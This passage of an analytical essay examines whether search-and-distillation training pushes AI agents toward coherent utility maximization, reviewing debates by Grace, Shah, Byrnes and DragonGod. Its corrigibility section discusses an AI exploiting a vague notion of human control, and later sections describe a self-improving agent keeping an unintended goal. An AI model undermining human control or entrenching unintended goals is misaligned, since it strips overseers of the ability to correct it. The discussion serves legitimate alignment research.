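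Answers that agree with each other can still be wrong, as with the self-consistency losses for game-playing agents. Predictable answers can also express incoherent preferences. If people often state a circular preference, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a model trained on their writing may easily predict each of these answers from the others, in which case the method would keep the cycle.

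### Scale, reinforcement learning and distilled search

None of these studies isolates the effect of distilled search on consistency. Molfetta and colleagues compared search with a rule-based control but didn't measure consistency. The preference studies measured consistency in finished models whose training differed in many ways.

The Qwen3 experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because its models share an architecture, but its results were mixed. There is even less evidence on the effect of reinforcement learning. The reasoning models in these studies had been trained with it, but Hägele and colleagues didn't compare the same model before and after.

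Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of Qwen3 model: ones trained only to predict text, ones further trained on human preferences, and ones also trained on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They used each to score the coherence of text from eight other models and compared the scores with those models' public ratings. As the scoring models got larger, the match improved most for the text-prediction models and least for those trained on human preferences, with the reasoning models in between. This suggests the type of reinforcement learning matters. But the study tests how well a model's coherence scores track quality, not whether the model's own choices are consistent.

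A direct test of distilled search could start with Molfetta and colleagues' three versions of Qwen3-4B-Base: the original, one trained on rule-based moves and one trained on moves chosen by search. Researchers could give each model the ladder test and ask it to evaluate board positions before and after its chosen move. The two training sets would need to have the same positions and style of explanation, so that only the source of the moves differed. If the search-trained model improved on board positions but not on the ladders, it would probably have learned more about games without becoming more consistent in general. To test expert iteration, researchers would also need to have the trained model guide the next search and then learn from its results.

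## From consistent values to coherent maximizers

Expert iteration trains a program to do well at one task. The broader claim in AI safety is that agents in general come closer to maximizing a single utility function as they become more capable. The training loop suggests an argument for this claim:

1. An agent with inconsistent values misses out on reward.
2. Search finds the choices that would have earned more.
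3. Distillation stores those corrections in the network.
4. More capable agents go through more search and distillation.
5. So more capable agents come closer to maximizing one utility function.

Steps 1 to 4 are each true under some conditions. Even if all four always held, they would imply only that an agent gets better at earning its training reward, which is weaker than step 5.

### When inconsistency costs reward

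*Agency and Coherence*, an essay on how training might produce coherent agents, quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An agent trades five apples for something on Monday and trades that for two oranges on Tuesday. It then trades the oranges for four apples, ending with one apple fewer than it started with. Training that rewards having more apples would discourage this sequence, even if no part of the agent checks whether its trades are consistent with each other.

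This only works if the trades come up in training, because training can only respond to losses that occur. Philosophers' money-pump arguments don't require the trades to happen. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* defines such an argument as one showing that an agent would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. That possibility may be enough to call a preference irrational. Some inconsistencies also cause no loss, such as adding 5 to every stored value for one turn.

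Other agents can make the losses more frequent. *Agency and Coherence* argues that an environment without other agents presents traps only by chance, while coherent competitors look for incoherent agents to exploit, so the pressure to be coherent should be weaker for most machine learning models, which train alone. AlphaZero does train against an opponent, but that opponent is a copy of itself with the same misjudgements.

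An agent can also lose more than it gains by becoming more coherent. A commenter on the essay compares an agent that never makes a mistake and takes 1 unit of time per step with one that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but takes 0.99 units. If the two race and a single mistake loses, the faster, less coherent agent wins an n-step race with probability 0.99ⁿ. This stays above one half up to 68 steps, so the less coherent agent wins more often than not on tasks up to that length.

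### From search to a lasting correction

Search finds a loss only if it looks far enough ahead to compare the bad choice with a real reward. In the items game without a discount, this never happens for endless swapping. In chess, search made Leela's large contradictions much rarer but did not eliminate them.

A network may also learn the correction too narrowly. For example, retraining protected KataGo against the attacks it was trained on but not against new variations of them.

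The claim that capable agents go through more of this process fits successive versions of AlphaZero better than AI systems in general. Stockfish gets stronger when it searches more positions, without retraining. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned from a fixed set of evaluations. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, and nobody has isolated the effect of distilled search on their consistency. The "hot mess" experiments don't settle this because they measured variation between answers, not contradictory preferences.

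When the whole process works, it leads towards the best policy for the training reward. If that reward also depends on the steps along the way, the policy may not fit a utility function over end states. So to conclude from consistent values that an agent maximizes outcomes, we need a separate reason to think it cares about outcomes.

### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

An older argument is meant to supply that reason from rationality alone. According to this argument, whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving those things consistent numerical values and maximizing their expected sum. Highly capable agents should therefore end up doing this, and they could be dangerous if their goals differ from ours.

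Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that twitches on the ground. Its behaviour is optimal under a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but they may have wanted to visit Paris. So if we only know that an agent maximizes expected utility, we can't infer that it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a critical response to Shah, accepts the argument as technically sound.

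Grace replies that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. Grace adds that behaviour can look coherent from outside even when the preferences behind it conflict.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had at $5. Some utility function fits these choices, for example one that rewards accepting offers. But if the program's goals are for its user to have money and a good membership, and it weighs the two differently in each decision, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

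This reply requires a way to identify an agent's internal preferences, and Grace admits that it isn't always clear what should count as an internal preference. Agents with value functions are easier if they store their estimates separately from the rewards they are trying to earn. AlphaZero's search gets final results from the rules of the game, so we can compare its values with those results. In the items game, the same comparison would distinguish an agent that wrongly expects 4 points from one that finds swapping itself rewarding.

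Grace describes three ways that pressure towards coherence could act. An agent could reform itself, the process that creates agents could favour coherent ones, or coherent agents could outcompete the rest. Expert iteration is part of the process that creates an agent, and it changes the network whether or not the agent notices a conflict. Grace concentrates on self-reform, and she expects the other routes to be similar but says she hasn't thought them through.

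Grace suggests that agents will usually stay close to their original preferences as they become more coherent. An agent that values a red ball at anything from 10 to 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. She also suggests that more coherent agents will waste less effort. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities, each undoing some of the others' work. She concludes that more coherent agents will generally pursue their goals more forcefully.

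Grace presents these as guesses, and she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still choose inconsistently between certain gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. Shah objects to the step from being intelligent to having goals. Grace starts with an agent that already has something like preferences, and says coherence arguments don't obviously apply to one that doesn't. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary of the debate, also accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

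Training can fill some gaps in the older argument. An agent that valued circular trades for their own sake would do badly if its reward depended on the final result, so training would tend to remove that preference. But then the agent's goal comes from the reward, and we can't infer it from coherence.

### Which preference to give up

Grace also asks whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. It will buy an apple for $2, sell it for $1 and repeat until it runs out of money, without ever making a trade it objects to. The agent's preferences imply that $1 is as good as $2, so even if we call this a waste, they give the agent no clear reason to want more coherent preferences.

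Even an agent that wants to be coherent may not know which preference to change. Someone watching the endless swap would infer that the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Giving up any one of these preferences would break the cycle.

| Preference given up | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| A over C | C, B, A |
| B over A | A, C, B |
| C over B | B, A, C |

The three orders are equally coherent, but only the first matches the points for stopping. With a discount below 1, exact training produces that order whatever numbers the table starts with, because the reward is fixed. The agent with the red balls differs in that its final preferences depend on its original ones.

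Outside a game, there may be no such reward to settle the matter. An assistant can face decisions that nobody scored in training, and it may keep working long after training ends. Its makers or users can still push its preferences in a particular direction. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays, which is coherent. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money, so the owner has a reason to change the AI. However, this pushes the AI towards its owner's preferences, which may themselves be inconsistent, and it only works if the owner notices the problem.

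### Caring about how things happen

An agent can also be consistent without caring only about final outcomes. Steven Byrnes, the reader who raised the example of someone trying to get out of debt honourably, argues this at length in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). He describes a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays one cent to exchange one pizza for another and ends up back with the first. The customer is wasting money if they care about which pizza they eat, but not if they are paying because they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

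Byrnes is interested in corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals. He sketches a system that scores each plan on whether it ends with lots of paperclips and whether humans remain in control. The control requirement isn't a ranking of final states, because an AI that took control from humans now and returned it much later would violate the requirement but satisfy a preference about the final state.

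The Bellman equation can represent preferences like this if the reward includes them. Suppose swapping B for C in the items game involves a lie, and the agent loses 1 point for it. With γ = 0.9, that swap is now worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so the agent stops at B for 2 points. Its values are correct, and more search won't change its choice. An observer who looked only at the final items would wrongly conclude that it liked B better than C. Expert iteration can make an agent better at keeping such a commitment, just as it can make one better at winning.

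The best reply comes from a critic in the comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. The critic argues that if the concept of humans remaining in control is vague or inconsistent, the agent may exploit it to satisfy its other preferences, until the long-term result depends mainly on the paperclips. The critic wants Byrnes to define the concept mathematically, at least for a toy environment, and show that it can withstand a powerful optimizer.

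Byrnes answers that a concept can be fuzzy and extend over time without being incoherent. He also argues that the AI would have no reason to remove its preference for human control, because a plan to do so would score badly on that preference. He can't formalize the concept, and says he is only rebutting the claim that this approach is bound to fail.

He accepts that powerful AIs will probably care about the distant future, and denies only that they must care about nothing else. He also concedes that an AI that cares only about paperclips will produce more of them than one that also cares about other things. Competition could therefore favour pure maximizers of outcomes, even if agents with other values never have a reason to become pure maximizers themselves.

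### The case against strong coherence

A more general objection concerns the kinds of values that learning produces. *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, a pseudonymous forum post (DragonGod, 2023), defines a strongly coherent system as one with fixed final goals. Such a system's decisions approximately maximize the expected value of a single, unchanging utility function over states.

DragonGod's argument has two premises. First, processes such as evolution and neural network training produce agents with many learned influences on their decisions, each stronger in some situations than in others. Second, such an agent won't choose to replace those influences with a single fixed goal, because that would destroy most of what it values. DragonGod would refuse a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximizer.

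DragonGod's earlier post, *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, cites humans and other mammals as evidence. Play, friendship and love probably helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but we value them for their own sake. DragonGod describes the post's conclusions as low-confidence speculation.

In the comments on *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, one reader replies that the parts of a mind that work together will achieve more than parts that get in each other's way, so the cooperating parts should win out and the whole agent should become more coherent. DragonGod answers that the strength of each part depends on the situation, so no fixed set of weights could combine them into one utility function. But a utility function can also depend on the situation if the situation is part of the state. Context-dependent choices contradict each other only if they conflict in the same relevant context.

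A commenter on the earlier post offers a middle position that fits the training evidence better than either extreme. Agents may fix the conflicts they notice between their values, at least in areas they care about, without becoming maximizers of a single function overall. Their values would remain separate but interfere with one another less often.

Another reply is that agents with messy values could still build a maximizer, whether or not they modify themselves. One commenter on the later post argues that showing this would be a terrible idea doesn't prevent it from happening. DragonGod responds that we can program fixed goals in simple virtual environments but don't know how to design a sophisticated real-world agent that way. AlphaZero reliably tries to win, but it operates in such a simple environment, and its designers chose the goal and built a search around it.

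### Preferences with gaps

A single utility function also requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the agent must prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, so it can't show that agents without complete preferences will choose badly, as *There are no coherence theorems* points out.

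An agent can have several objectives and still have complete preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who cares about both apples and oranges. The shopper is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, so they can still compare the bundles. Preferences are incomplete only if the agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them.

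We can represent an agent like this with several utility functions and say that it prefers one option to another only when the first has higher utility under every function. In the following example, A− is a slightly worse version of A.

| Option | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| A− | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

Both functions rank A above A−, but one ranks B above both and the other ranks it below both. If the agent accepts any trade it doesn't object to, it may swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off than when it started. This is the strongest reason to think incomplete preferences are a defect.

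*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After trading A for B, the agent would then refuse to trade B for A−. Search can also prevent the loss if the agent knows which offers are coming, because it can see that the two trades would leave it with A− when it could have kept A. So an agent can stop wasting resources without starting to maximize a single utility function.

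However, the policy requires memory, because the agent should trade B for A− after some histories but not others. A value function that sees only the current item can't represent this rule. Giving each item a single number also makes every pair of items comparable. Expert iteration with a single numerical value therefore tends to produce complete preferences, whether or not rationality requires them, unless the designers add the history to the state or use more than one value.

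The same thing can happen when people collect data about preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of making people choose between two answers without letting them say that the answers aren't comparable, which it notes can make a fully rational agent look less than rational. Mazeika and colleagues also made language models choose one of two outcomes, so a good fit to one utility function may partly reflect the format of the questions.

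### Correcting an estimate or changing a goal

The items game clearly separates what the agent ultimately wants, which is only the points for stopping, from what is merely useful for getting them. When training lowers the value of A from 4 to 2.43, it corrects the agent's estimate of how useful A is without changing the goal.

In people, the two are harder to separate. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* notes that we can acquire values directly from others, for example by hearing that broccoli is healthy. A catchy message that tells people to spread it can make them value spreading it, even if this serves nothing else they want. Wentworth treats such values as errors in a cache. But if someone comes to care about spreading the message for its own sake, they have a new goal, and we can no longer call it a mistake just because it doesn't serve their original ones. In a comment on the post, Byrnes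 adds that people also do things simply because they are pleasant at the time.

Changing the rewards can help tell the two apart. Suppose stopping at C now earns nothing and the agent knows this. With γ = 0.9, the correct values become 1.8 for A, 2 for B and 1.62 for C. An agent that wanted C only for the points should now stop at B, swapping to A and then to B if it starts at C. An agent that had come to value C for itself would still go to C and stop there.

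Further training on the new rewards could change that agent's behaviour, but more search alone wouldn't, because the search would evaluate each plan using the agent's current values. So an agent that keeps improving itself after its original training has ended may remove contradictions among its values while preserving a goal that nobody intended.

### Consistency outside the training task

The toy coherence theorem can't detect incoherence when each outcome can be reached in only one way. A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* points out that this applies to language models if the state is the whole text so far, because they write by adding one short piece of text at a time. Every language model then counts as coherent, no matter how much its answers contradict one another. An informative test has to group texts by their meaning or effects, and different groupings can give different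 results.

Consistency in one task also doesn't automatically carry over to choices between tasks. Suppose an agent learns to play chess and Go perfectly, training on each separately with a reward for winning. If it then has to lose one game to win the other, it might sacrifice the chess game on one occasion and the Go game on the next, in otherwise identical circumstances. Neither reward determines how much a win in one game is worth in terms of the other, so search within either game wouldn't correct the inconsistency. For distillation to make these choices consistent, training would have to include decisions between the two games and a score that covers both.
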